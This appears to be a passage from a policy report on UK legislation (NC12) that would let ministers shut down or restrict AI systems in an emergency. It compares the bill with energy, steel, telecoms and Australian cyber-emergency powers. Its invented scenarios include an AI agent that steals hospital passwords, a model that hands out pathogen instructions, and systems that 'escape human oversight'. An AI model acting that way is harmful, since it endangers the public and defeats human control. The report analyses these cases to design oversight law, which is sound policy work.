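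The clause allowing **"any other action necessary"** is limited to some extent by the word "necessary" and the stated aim of controlling the risk from an AI emergency. But it has no equivalent of the 2004 Act's list of forbidden measures. Officials might claim power to seize machines, delete a model or make its developer retrain it. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, which here are closing premises and turning off systems, so the broadest readings would probably fail.

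The same phrase is the only part of NC12 that expressly allows more than closing and switching off, so the minister could use it to block one of a system's connections. But it applies only when the minister or an official suspects an offence. Oddly, this means an operator under suspicion might receive a milder order than a law-abiding one, which can only be ordered to shut down.

### Borderline cases

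The phrase "large-scale disruption" causes most difficulty in cases that are neither obvious catastrophes nor obvious pretexts. All of these are invented.

| Case | Does NC12 apply? | Would a shutdown help? |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a public chatbot to write code that locks one hospital trust's records | Probably, if one trust is "large-scale" | No, because the code is already in the hospital |
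| A faulty update to an AI scheduling tool stops ambulance dispatch in one region | Probably, because an "operational" compromise needs no attacker | Only if staff can dispatch ambulances without the tool |
| An agent has stolen hospital passwords but has not used them | Arguably, because the theft has already compromised security | Yes, unless the agent has passed the passwords on |
| AI trading agents work as designed and cause a market crash | Doubtful, because no network may be compromised | Perhaps, though a sudden halt could worsen the crash |
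| A model gives many people instructions for making a pathogen | No, unless the danger comes from a compromised network | Partly, because some people already have the instructions |

As the chatbot and pathogen examples show, NC12 would let a minister switch off a chatbot after the damage was done, but not a model that was still providing instructions for a weapon. Defining "large-scale" more exactly would not fix this, because NC12 names the wrong harm and does not require that a shutdown would help.

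A minimum number of affected people could still serve as a guide, with an exception for cases where nobody can count them in time. Another test could be whether the affected services can contain the problem themselves. For example, a minister would not need to intervene if an ambulance service could restore the old version of its software in twenty minutes.

### A ladder of measures

NC12 gives a minister facing an honest operator a choice between shutting down an AI system and shutting down a data centre. A ladder of measures would add gentler steps. In the hospital case it might look like this:

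| Step | What the minister orders | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | The data centre hands over its logs and shows officials which machines the agent is using | Nobody |
| **Restrict one function** | The operator blocks the agent's connections to outside networks | Users who need those connections |
| **Suspend one model** | The operator stops the model on which the agent runs | Everyone who uses that model in the data centre |
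| **Isolate** | The operator disconnects the affected machines but leaves them on, which preserves evidence | Customers who share those machines |
| **Shut down** | The operator closes the building | The payment firms and every other customer |

A least-intrusive-measure rule would then require the minister to choose the lowest step on the ladder that is reasonably likely to work in the time available. The reference to time is essential because, if the minister had to try each step in turn, the six hours could run out before the minister reached one that worked.

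Under this rule, the minister would probably block the agent's connections or isolate its machines, and card payments would continue. The minister could also act in the first hour, on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken order would do limited damage.

The minister might pick too low a step, and the agent would keep spreading. A direction could guard against this by naming the next step in advance. For example, it could require the operator to isolate the machines now and close the building if the agent is still active at three o'clock. The operator would have time to warn its other customers, and the minister would not need to start the process again.

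In the pretext case, the minister would have to explain why the entire service must go offline and not just the function that supposedly threatens security. But a dishonest minister could also abuse the gentler steps. An order to "restrict one function" might stop the service from answering questions about the government, and the public would be less likely to notice that than a shutdown. Every step should therefore require an emergency, and harsher steps should require stronger evidence.

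A list of forbidden orders, like the one in the 2004 Act, would also help. It could bar ministers from using the power to alter a system's political content or to make a developer work for the government. This would weaken threats like the one Hegseth made against Anthropic, because a British minister could not lawfully carry them out under this power.

A bare duty to "consider" gentler measures would not be enough. Hegseth had such a duty, but his six letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. If a minister had to write two sentences on why each lower step would fail, the task would take minutes and give a court something to check. The minister would have to write them by the time of the order. Administrative Law Matters records that in the Canadian case, the government's lawyers argued afterwards that soldiers had lacked the training and equipment to help the police, and the judges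 replied that the Cabinet should have provided that evidence itself.

The Canadian bank freezes also relied on an order that described its target loosely and left private companies to work out who was covered. The Federal Court of Appeal's own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), calls the scheme "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". Banks had to disclose, without a warrant, the property of anyone they had "reason to believe" was a target, and the court held that this breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A data centre told to isolate "all systems linked to the agent" would face a similar problem and might disconnect many of its customers to be safe. The direction should therefore name the customer account or the machines to be isolated.

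### Compute and capability thresholds

Some AI laws apply because of a model's characteristics, whether or not there is an emergency. A compute threshold, for instance, is based on the number of calculations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this figure before release, and a minister would find it hard to invent one, but it doesn't measure whether the model is currently doing harm.

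A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to produce now would take an eighth as many in two years, and a growing number of dangerous models would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more harmless models above it.

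The CSR Bill's method of selecting data centres has a similar weakness. Narayan told MPs in committee that the Bill uses a site's capacity as a proxy for its importance, according to Parallel Parliament. Small sites that essential services depend on can fall below the capacity threshold, and the Bill's separate rules for critical suppliers cover them only partly. A compute threshold would need similar backup rules for small but dangerous models.

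A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It measures the danger more directly, and developers can't avoid it by using a more efficient training method. But somebody has to test the model, and the result can depend on what tools the testers give it and how hard they try. Also, an ability that only the best model has this year may be common in two years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover most of the market.

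ControlAI treats wording in NC12 as a definition of superintelligence. That wording describes systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". Testers could look for signs of the first two capabilities in a closed environment, but they could not test in advance whether a model can upend international stability, so the definition would be useless as a trigger.

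Thresholds are better suited to deciding which developers and data centres must prepare, by installing isolation equipment, running exercises and sharing test results. Ministers could update the thresholds every year, and a badly set one would cost a company money without taking its service offline. For the shutdown order itself, a trigger based on harm would probably take longer to become outdated. The 2004 Act's list of harms covers the AI agent in the hospital case without amendment, although Parliament wrote the list long before anyone had built such an agent.

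Training needs a different trigger, because waiting for harm is no use against a model so dangerous that the first harm would be too late to stop. NC12 does not cover models in training anyway. A power to pause training would have to rely on evidence of what the model can do. Since no harm would have occurred yet, the minister would have little evidence except test results, so it is especially important that someone independent of both the government and the developer can repeat the tests.

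## Precedents in energy and industrial supply law

Ministers can already order a named company to run a power station, ration fuel or keep a furnace alight. Most of these orders keep something running, whereas NC12 would turn something off. But those who drafted these powers faced the same choices about trigger, target and duration, and governments have since used several of the powers, showing how those choices work in practice.

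### Fuel and electricity in Britain

The *Energy Act 1976* lets the Secretary of State restrict the use of fuel or electricity at any time if this seems desirable to conserve energy, after consulting consumers and suppliers. Much wider powers over production and supply, including directions to individual companies, are mostly available only while an Order in Council, made by the monarch on ministers' advice, is in force.

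Ministers can obtain an Order in Council to meet Britain's obligations to the International Energy Agency, whose members help each other in an oil shortage. They can also obtain one if an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity makes exceptional powers necessary "in Her Majesty's opinion". In practice, ministers form that opinion, so the test is largely subjective.

Under an Order in Council, ministers can tell refineries what to produce, tell suppliers whom to supply "anywhere in the world", and tell factories when they may burn fuel. They can also authorise companies to break contracts or other legal obligations that get in the way.

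An emergency Order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after 12 months unless they renew it. They can renew it any number of times. Neither limit applies to an Order that ministers obtain to meet Britain's international obligations. The 28-day period pauses while Parliament is dissolved or the Commons is away for more than four days.

This gap mattered in September 2000, when hauliers and farmers protesting against fuel tax blockaded refineries and depots. Petrol stations ran dry within days, and the government obtained an Order in Council on 11 September. The Commons was in its summer recess, so the time limit did not start to run. Ministers could now reserve petrol for essential users, but many tanker drivers were unwilling to pass the protesters, and ordering an oil company to act could not directly change that. The blockades ended on 14 September. The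 government was also pressing the oil companies hard and public support for the protest was weakening, so it is difficult to tell how much the legal powers contributed.

During the oil shortage of 1973, Parliament passed the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973* (1973), which it described as "temporary provision". The 1976 Act made similar powers permanent.

Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 is simpler and looser. Under *Part III Miscellaneous and Supplemental* (2022), the minister can, after consulting electricity companies, give them directions when doing so appears "requisite or expedient" to protect buildings and installations or to mitigate a civil emergency. A civil emergency is anything that, in the minister's opinion, is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The minister can give general directions or order a company to do one particular thing, and a direction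 has no fixed end date.

Under section 96, the minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, except where the minister thinks disclosure would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. The second exception is very wide, because almost any order to a company affects its commercial interests. The minister can also forbid the company to reveal the direction. The absence of published directions would therefore not prove that ministers had never used the power.

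The most useful part of this system for AI is its planning. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) explains how officials would use their emergency powers to ration electricity by disconnecting areas in rotation. It lists the order of disconnection and the criteria for "protected sites" that would keep their supply. A similar list for data centres could identify the payment firms in the hospital case in advance, so the minister would not have to find them in the first hour of the emergency.

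### The steel Act of 2025

In spring 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain. The government had offered it £500 million in March to help convert the site to cleaner production. Coal was running short, and a furnace that goes cold is extremely difficult to restart.

The government recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* became law that day. According to Ghazi in *Anything but Ironclad*, ministers published the Bill less than two hours before the debates began. The Commons spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four.

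The Act applies even without an emergency if it "appears" to the minister that a steel company has stopped, or might stop, using certain assets in England, and the minister "considers" that their continued use is in the public interest. The minister can then direct the company and its managers to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings.

If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company could do. Officials can enter the site by force and charge the company for the cost. A manager who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. The minister may pay compensation but does not have to.

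Unlike NC12, the Act states a narrow purpose. Every direction must aim to secure the "continued and safe use" of assets that the minister has named in a written notice. The Act also protects people from being sued for obeying a direction.

The Act has no expiry date. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told MPs he did not want the powers "a minute longer than is necessary", and peers tabled amendments that would have ended either the whole Act or the power to give directions. They did not put these to a vote once the government had promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks and hold a fuller debate later. Ghazi points out that none of these assurances was legally binding. Ministers kept up the updates, and in February 2026 the Department for Business and Trade's *British Steel* (2026) repeated that the directions would end "once a solution is found".

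Reaching a solution took 15 months and a second Act. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 contributions to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26* (2025) records a minister telling the Lords in April 2025 that the first Act was not about nationalisation. But talks with Jingye failed, and the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* (2026) dates the new Act to 15 July 2026. The government nationalised British Steel the next day.

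The government had spent £377 million to keep the furnaces alight by the end of January 2026, or about £1.3 million a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). Haines (2026) reported in *Government spends £377 million to save UK's last two steel blast furnaces* that at that rate the total could have passed £1.5 billion by 2028. The National Audit Office also found that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy".

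Officials had expected some of this. The department's most senior civil servant agreed with taking control but could not vouch for the plan's value for money or feasibility, because there had been no time to assess them. He asked Reynolds for a written instruction to go ahead (Markson, 2025, *British Steel*).

An expiry date would have forced ministers to return to Parliament with a plan, perhaps in the autumn of 2025. But Jingye would also have known exactly how long it had to hold out, and the furnaces could have closed if the talks had run past the date. Letting Parliament extend the date by a vote would have avoided most of this difficulty.

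The 2026 Act's main powers to transfer ownership expire after two years, and ministers can extend them only with Parliament's approval and by two years at a time (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). MPs rejected a ban on any extension by 266 votes to 81, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Chris McDonald, the industry minister, said the government did not intend to extend the powers but wanted the flexibility because the times were volatile. He also used the first emergency power, the 2025 Act, as a reason for granting a larger one, arguing that British Steel would be "trapped" in the 2025 Act unless MPs passed the new one (Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Chris McDonald contributions to the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27* (2026)).

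Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty and called the compensation on offer "virtually zero", according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). A British minister who closed a foreign company's data centre for months could face a similar claim.

### American power plants and the 90-day order

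Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the energy secretary order whatever temporary connections and generation seem best suited to an emergency, without notice or a hearing. The secretary can use this power in wartime, or on finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating plant, or "other causes".

In 2015, Congress set a 90-day limit on orders that might conflict with environmental law, as orders to burn coal often do. But the secretary can renew such an order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as the emergency requires. The same amendment protected companies that break environmental rules by obeying an order.

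For decades the Energy Department used the power mainly in storms, heatwaves and blackouts, usually at the request of a grid operator or utility. Some orders still lasted a long time. From 2017 the department repeatedly renewed an order for two old coal units at Yorktown, Virginia, until a new transmission line opened in 2019. But the grid operator had requested that order, and everyone knew it would end when the line opened.

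On 23 May 2025 the department used section 202(c) differently, to keep a coal plant open when neither its owner nor the regional grid operator had asked for this. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close eight days later, under a plan that its owner, Consumers Energy, had agreed to years before. The department cited the risk of shortages that summer and ordered Consumers Energy and the grid operator to keep the plant open for 90 days. It renewed the order in August and November.

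By the end of 2025, the US Department of Energy had issued ten emergency orders to keep six power plants, five of them coal-fired, available past their planned retirement dates, and it continued to renew the orders in 2026. One of the coal units, at Craig in Colorado, had broken down shortly before its order was issued, so its owners had to repair a unit they were about to retire.

Consumers Energy put the net cost of running Campbell at $135 million by the end of 2025. Federal regulators allowed it to recover such costs from electricity customers across much of the Midwest, including in states that had no say in the plant's future. In a report for environmental groups, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that keeping open every large fossil-fuel plant due to retire by the end of 2028 could cost more than $3 billion a year.

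The department argues that electricity demand is rising quickly, partly because of AI data centres, while dependable plants are closing faster than companies can replace them. If it had to wait for a blackout, the plant it needed might no longer exist. This is a reasonable argument for an early trigger, and anyone who wants a minister to act before an AI agent reaches the hospitals needs a similar one.

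Opponents, including Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups, reply that a risk of shortages some years away is a planning problem, not an emergency. Under American law, states make most decisions about which power plants to build or close. The regional grid operator had also secured more capacity for summer 2025 than its target required.

The opponents have the better case on Campbell. Everybody had expected the closure for years, so it was not sudden. The department cited summer demand to justify its first order but kept the plant open through the winter. Each order was short, as Congress intended, but the department never had to show that it was trying to end the emergency.

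The short orders also make judicial review harder. A challenger must ask the department to reconsider, which can take 30 days, before going to a federal appeals court. Michigan and the environmental groups challenged the orders in the D.C. Circuit, but each order was likely to expire before the judges could rule on it. American courts can still hear a dispute that keeps recurring and ends too quickly for review, but a plant can stay open for several renewals before a court rules on the first order.

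### Foreign owners in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's Energy Security Act dates from the oil crisis of the 1970s. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German parliament added a power to place an energy company under trusteeship. The economy ministry can use it if there is a concrete danger that a company running critical energy infrastructure will stop doing its job and thereby threaten the security of supply. A trustee then controls the company, but its owner keeps the shares. Each trusteeship order lasts up to six months, and the ministry can extend it by up to six months at a time.

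On 16 September 2022, the ministry used the power to make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, the trustee of two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries, including the one at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. Banks, insurers and other suppliers were abandoning the subsidiaries because Rosneft owned them.

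Rosneft sued, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it on 14 March 2023, the day before the first order expired. The court accepted that the loss of business partners had endangered the refineries' work. It also held that the ministry could act without hearing Rosneft first, because a warning might have given the company time to move assets out of reach. The judges examined the evidence of danger in detail and finished within six months, which is quick for a case of this size but far too slow for the pretext case.

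By September 2025 the ministry had extended the trusteeship six times, most recently to March 2026. It was waiting for Rosneft to sell, but Rosneft was in no hurry to do so. The German power can be used only under much stricter conditions than the American one, and a court upheld its use, but it also led to a "temporary" measure that lasted for years. Strict conditions for issuing an order do not ensure that it will end if ending it depends on someone with no reason to cooperate.

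The Netherlands passed the Goods Availability Act in 1952, early in the Cold War, so that the government could keep essential goods available in an emergency. The government had never used it against a company in this way until 30 September 2025, when the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, applied it to Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech.

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. Karremans said there were serious failings in how the company was run and feared that its owner, Wingtech, would move production and know-how out of Europe. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might lead to this for up to a year, while normal production continued. Wingtech called the order politically motivated. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive at the request of other managers.

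China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made many of its chips in Europe but sent about 70% of its products to China for packaging, the final step before sale. The original order was intended to protect Europe's chip supply, but it helped cause a shortage. Within weeks carmakers were warning of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America.

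Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after talks with Beijing and after China had begun to allow some exports again. The court's suspension of the chief executive remained in place, and the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company were still in conflict. The Act had given Karremans control over decisions in Nijmegen, but not over the factory in China that finished the chips.

### What carries over to AI

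The time limits in these laws varied widely, but the length of the first period had little effect on how long the measures lasted.

| Power | First period | What it takes to continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy Act 1976** (emergency Order) | 28 days | A vote of both Houses, then another every 12 months | The protests of 2000 ended within days |
| **Electricity Act 1989, section 96** | No limit | Nothing | Ministers may keep directions secret |
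| **Steel Act 2025** | No limit | Nothing | 15 months, then nationalisation |
| **Section 202(c)** | Up to 90 days where environmental law may conflict | A new order from the same department | Campbell stayed open through repeated renewals |
| **German trusteeship** | Up to six months | An extension by the same ministry | Six extensions by September 2025 |
| **Dutch order on Nexperia** | Up to one year | The minister did not seek to continue it | Suspended after seven weeks |

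In the American and German cases, the people who made the order also decided whether to renew it. An AI power with a 72-hour limit could fail in the same way. The Yorktown order suggests a better approach, which is to name the event that will end the order. In the hospital case, that might be confirmation from the AI Security Institute that the agent no longer has access to the data centre. To renew the order, the minister would have to explain what had prevented this, and someone else should decide whether the explanation was good enough.

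Governments also use old powers in situations that legislators did not foresee. Congress in 1935 was not considering the retirement of coal plants, and Dutch legislators in 1952 were not considering Chinese ownership of a chipmaker. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic is a similar case. Terms such as "other causes" and "public interest" remain usable for decades because they fit almost anything. A drafter who wants an AI power to survive changes in technology should therefore define the technology broadly but the harm and the purpose narrowly.

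Other lessons do not transfer to AI, because a power station has one location and usually one operator. If the energy secretary orders the Campbell plant to stay open, the target of the order is clear and inspectors can see whether the plant is running. The developer of an AI system, the customer using it and the owner of the data centre may be three companies in three countries, and a copy of the system can start running elsewhere within minutes. Nexperia is a closer comparison than any power plant, because its business crossed borders and the order reached only part of it. If a British minister restricted a foreign developer's model, the developer or its government might similarly withdraw other services on which British hospitals relied.

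Claims about electricity are also easier to check than claims about AI. Grid operators publish forecasts and run auctions, so Michigan could compare the department's claim of an emergency with figures it had not produced. No one publishes an equivalent forecast of the danger from AI agents, so a court may have only the minister's account.

Finally, a mistaken AI shutdown is usually easier to reverse than the closure of a steelworks. In April 2025 the government could argue that Britain might lose the furnaces for good if they went cold, which made the haste and the open-ended powers easier to defend. An operator that isolates an AI system can normally keep the model and its data intact and reconnect it the next day. The minister therefore has less reason to issue an order with no end date.

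## Precedents in telecoms and digital infrastructure law

What a telephone network does changes far more over forty years than what a power station does. When Parliament passed section 94 of the *Telecommunications Act 1984*, Britain had no commercial mobile phones and no public internet, and an operator knew little about its customers beyond their names, numbers and bills. The section stayed in force until 2019, by which time ministers had used it to give the intelligence agencies records of where people's phones were and when people went online.

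### Section 94 and the secret directions

Section 94 let a minister give a telecoms operator "directions of a general character", or order it to do or not do "a particular thing". The minister could act whenever this appeared "requisite or expedient" in the interests of national security or of relations with a foreign government. The only procedural condition was that the minister consult the operator first. The Act did not list what a minister could order, set an end date or require anyone independent to check the directions.

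The minister had to put a copy of each direction before Parliament, unless the minister thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. The minister could also, on the same grounds, forbid the operator to reveal the direction. In 2003 Parliament replaced "requisite or expedient" with "necessary" and required the minister to believe that each new direction was proportionate, but it did not change the secrecy provisions.

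GCHQ obtained directions in 1998 and then regularly from 2001, and MI5 did so from 2005. The directions required operators to hand over communications data in bulk, meaning the "who, when, where and how" of calls and internet use but not the content. Most of the data concerned people of no interest to the agencies. Governments changed the surveillance laws several times in these years without telling Parliament about the practice. The government acknowledged it only in November 2015, when it published a draft of what became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

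The campaign group Privacy International was already challenging the agencies' use of bulk data in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about them. In its first judgment, *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the tribunal held that the practice was lawful under British domestic law because the "clear words" of section 94 covered it. But it also held that the practice had breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights until November 2015, because the public could not have foreseen it and the two commissioners who shared responsibility for oversight had not supervised it adequately.

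The first of these findings should worry anyone drafting an AI power. Parliament could not have been thinking of mobile phone location data in 1984, but the tribunal saw no reason to read the statute's words more narrowly than they were written.

### How a minister's power passed to officials

Only the minister could give a direction under section 94, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018) describes how GCHQ usually chose which data to collect. GCHQ would tell the foreign secretary roughly what data it needed, and the foreign secretary would sign a direction covering every communication on the operator's network, to be supplied "if requested" by GCHQ. GCHQ then made its requests sometimes by letter and sometimes only by word of mouth, and did not always show the operator the direction.

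The tribunal wrote, "In form a general direction was a carte blanche". An operator that received an oral request could not tell whether the request went beyond what the foreign secretary had approved. The tribunal held that most of the relevant directions made between November 2001 and November 2012 were unlawful. Some let officials make the minister's decision, and those made after the 2003 amendment were also disproportionate.

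The tribunal found this out only with some effort. A GCHQ witness first said that officials played "a purely formal" part and that the foreign secretary always decided which data to collect. When the tribunal asked for details, he made substantial corrections, and Privacy International's lawyers cross-examined him about them. A commissioner had reviewed the directions in 2016 and recommended making them more specific. His account of how GCHQ specified the data also made the process sound more orderly than it was.

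In GCHQ's defence, the tribunal found that the data it took was necessary for national security and proportionate, and found no evidence that it had asked for more than it described to ministers. From about 2014 the foreign secretary was in practice deciding what to collect. The tribunal therefore refused to quash the directions. Section 94 is a case of drift more than of bad faith. But the restraint came from GCHQ's internal rules, and a less scrupulous agency could have used the same section without them.

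The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2020 that national law could not make operators hand over such data indiscriminately. The government then conceded that section 94 had no clear rules on its scope, no limit on how long a direction lasted, and no binding review by a court or independent body. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal recorded these concessions and declared the section incompatible with EU law, more than two years after its repeal. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2024) concluded the case in March 2024, nearly nine years after Privacy International brought it.

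The lack of a time limit was probably the main reason the practice continued. GCHQ had asked for broad directions in November 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, when nobody knew what it would need next, and the tribunal thought that understandable. But some of those directions were still in force 14 years later, and no minister had been required to justify them again when Parliament tightened the law in 2003. Automatic expiry would have made a minister decide whether to renew them, though secret renewals might have become a formality.

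Section 94 was fairly narrow in other respects. It applied to telecoms operators and could be used only for national security or foreign relations. Neither limit prevented the drift, because "a particular thing" could be anything. An AI power therefore needs a closed list of measures as well as a narrow purpose. Otherwise an order to inspect a data centre's logs during an attack could become a permanent requirement to hand over what people ask their chatbots.

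The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 but still allows bulk collection, under warrants that both a minister and a judge must approve (the "double lock"). The agencies could evidently get the power by asking for it openly, which makes the years of secrecy harder to excuse.

### The removal of Huawei

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* gave ministers a much more specific power. The government modelled the vendor-related directions in the CSR Bill on it. Before restricting a supplier, a minister who thinks it is a risk to national security must designate it in a notice. The minister can then direct telecoms operators to limit or stop using that supplier's goods and services, but only if the minister considers the direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate.

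Before acting, the minister must consult the operators and the supplier as far as is reasonably practicable. The minister must also give reasons in the direction and put a copy before Parliament. National security can override all three duties, so a minister could still act in secret. But a secret direction under the 2021 Act can concern only a designated supplier's products, so it could not require an operator to hand over its customers' call records in general.

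The one prominent use of the power so far concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In January 2020 the government decided to cap Huawei's share of new networks. In July, after American sanctions cast doubt on Huawei's supply of chips, the government decided to remove the company from 5G altogether. Operators began planning for this before any order bound them. On 13 October 2022, after a four-week consultation with Huawei and the operators, ministers sent 35 operators directions that put the policy "on a legal footing", according to the government's announcement, *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

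Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK* lists the main steps:

| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35% of the full-fibre access network |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core, which controls the rest |
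| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks completely |

The consultation led to later deadlines for operators, which got another 11 months to clear the core and three more to meet the fibre limit, according to Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators*. ISPreview's *Gov Hands Huawei Legal Notices to UK Mobile and Broadband ISPs* (2022) reported that an operator that missed a deadline could be fined up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. Even so, BT had some older mobile services running on Huawei core equipment when the extended deadline passed. The final deadline is a year away, so it is too early to say whether the directions have worked.

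Ministers had Ofcom monitor compliance, and Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* shows that it collected information on the 12 requirements in the directions. The government also published a standard version of the direction and its reasons for designating Huawei. Nobody outside government can tell whether ministers have issued other directions in secret.

The most useful document for AI may be the *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* (2022), because it explains why ministers singled out Huawei rather than its competitors. It argues that the combined risks from Huawei "significantly exceed" those from other suppliers and that ordinary measures could not manage them. Huawei always denied being a security threat, and Washington strongly influenced the timing of the July 2020 decision. But critics can challenge the reasons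 given in the notice. A duty to compare the target with its competitors would have forced the US Commerce Department to answer Anthropic's complaint that rival models could do the same things as Anthropic's.

The 2021 Act is much less useful as a precedent for acting quickly. The government took more than two years to go from its decision in July 2020 to a binding order, and the order allowed five more years for the work. That delay was tolerable for equipment that might be exploited one day, but a power that slow would be useless against an AI agent already in a hospital's network.

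### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia has the closest existing law to the power Sobel wants. Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in December 2021, lets the government tell a company how to respond to a serious cyber-attack. If such instructions would not work, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber-intelligence agency, can take over the response on the company's own computers.

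The home affairs minister must personally be satisfied that four conditions exist:

- An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
- It has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset, such as a major hospital or an electricity network.
- There is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
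- No existing regulatory system could provide a "practical and effective response".

NC12 has no such last-resort condition and does not cover an attack that has not yet begun. Even in Australia, the words "practical and effective" mean that the minister does not have to wait for a slow regulator to fail first.

If the conditions exist, the minister can authorise three kinds of order. The conditions become stricter as the orders become more intrusive.

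| Power | What it involves | Further conditions | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information direction** | The company hands over information about the incident | It is likely to help the response | Home affairs minister |
| **Action direction** | The company does, or refrains from doing, a specified thing | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | Home affairs minister |
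| **Intervention request** | ASD enters the company's systems to analyse them, change or restore data, or disconnect machines | As for an action direction, and an action direction would not be a practical and effective response | Home affairs minister, prime minister and defence minister |

The Act lets ministers act quickly. The minister can give an authorisation orally, and the two other ministers who must agree to an intervention can also do so orally, provided each decision is recorded in writing within 48 hours. The minister must consult the company before an action direction or an intervention, unless the delay would frustrate the response.

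An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can issue another, but must consider how many have already been issued. The minister must also revoke an authorisation that is no longer needed, and the department must tell the minister when that is the case. These rules are better than the rule for the American coal-plant orders, though the same minister still decides whether the emergency has ended.

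Disobeying an action direction can lead to up to two years in prison. A company that obeys one in good faith is immune from claims for damages. The Act also sets some absolute limits. No order can involve hacking back at the attacker, and an information direction cannot bypass the ordinary legal protections for private communications, a limit that section 94 lacked.

### Arguments over Part 3A

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) justified the powers by citing a company that would not cooperate. Its head, Rachel Noble, told a parliamentary committee in June 2021 that the agency had learned of a serious attack on a well-known business from the media. The company's lawyers got involved, and after two weeks ASD could still give it only general advice. Three months later, attackers got in again. Noble did not name the company, so it never gave its side in public. But her account supports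 the premise that a company under attack may resist help it needs, even if it isn't malicious.

Technology companies objected most to the intervention power. Microsoft argued that officials who stepped in during an attack would not understand the systems and would add to the confusion. An engineer who removes the wrong machine can cause the outage the attacker wanted. Amazon Web Services and others wanted clearer triggers for the power and more independent scrutiny, and industry groups warned that other governments would copy the law.

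Microsoft had a good point, but it counts against ASD operating a company's machines more than against an order to disconnect them. A data centre's own engineers, who know the building, would carry out a disconnection order. They might still disconnect the wrong customer if officials had identified the wrong machines, which is a reason to use an information direction first.

The scheme is weakest in how it limits legal challenges. Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 gives people a simpler way to challenge government decisions and, usually, a right to written reasons. Parliament excluded decisions under Part 3A from the Act, arguing that litigation could delay an urgent response. It also provided no merits appeal. Companies can still go to the High Court or the Federal Court under older powers, and the constitution protects the High Court's power. But they must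 make their case without a right to know the minister's reasons. The risk of delay does not justify denying them that right, because the minister could give the reasons a week after the attack.

The department must report to Parliament's committee on intelligence and security after each incident in which it used the powers, and include the number of authorisations in an annual report.

### Why Australia widened the powers

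Part 3A had its first big test in September 2022, less than a year after it came into force, when a hacker stole the personal details of up to 9.8 million customers of Optus, a telecoms company. Clare O'Neil, the home affairs minister, later said the law was "bloody useless" in that incident.

The power was useless in the Optus breach because it had been written for another kind of emergency. By the time the government got involved, the data was gone and there was no machine to disconnect. Officials needed Optus to tell banks and government agencies quickly whose identity documents were at risk. The power covered orders to respond to an attack, and it was not clear that this included orders to limit the attack's consequences.

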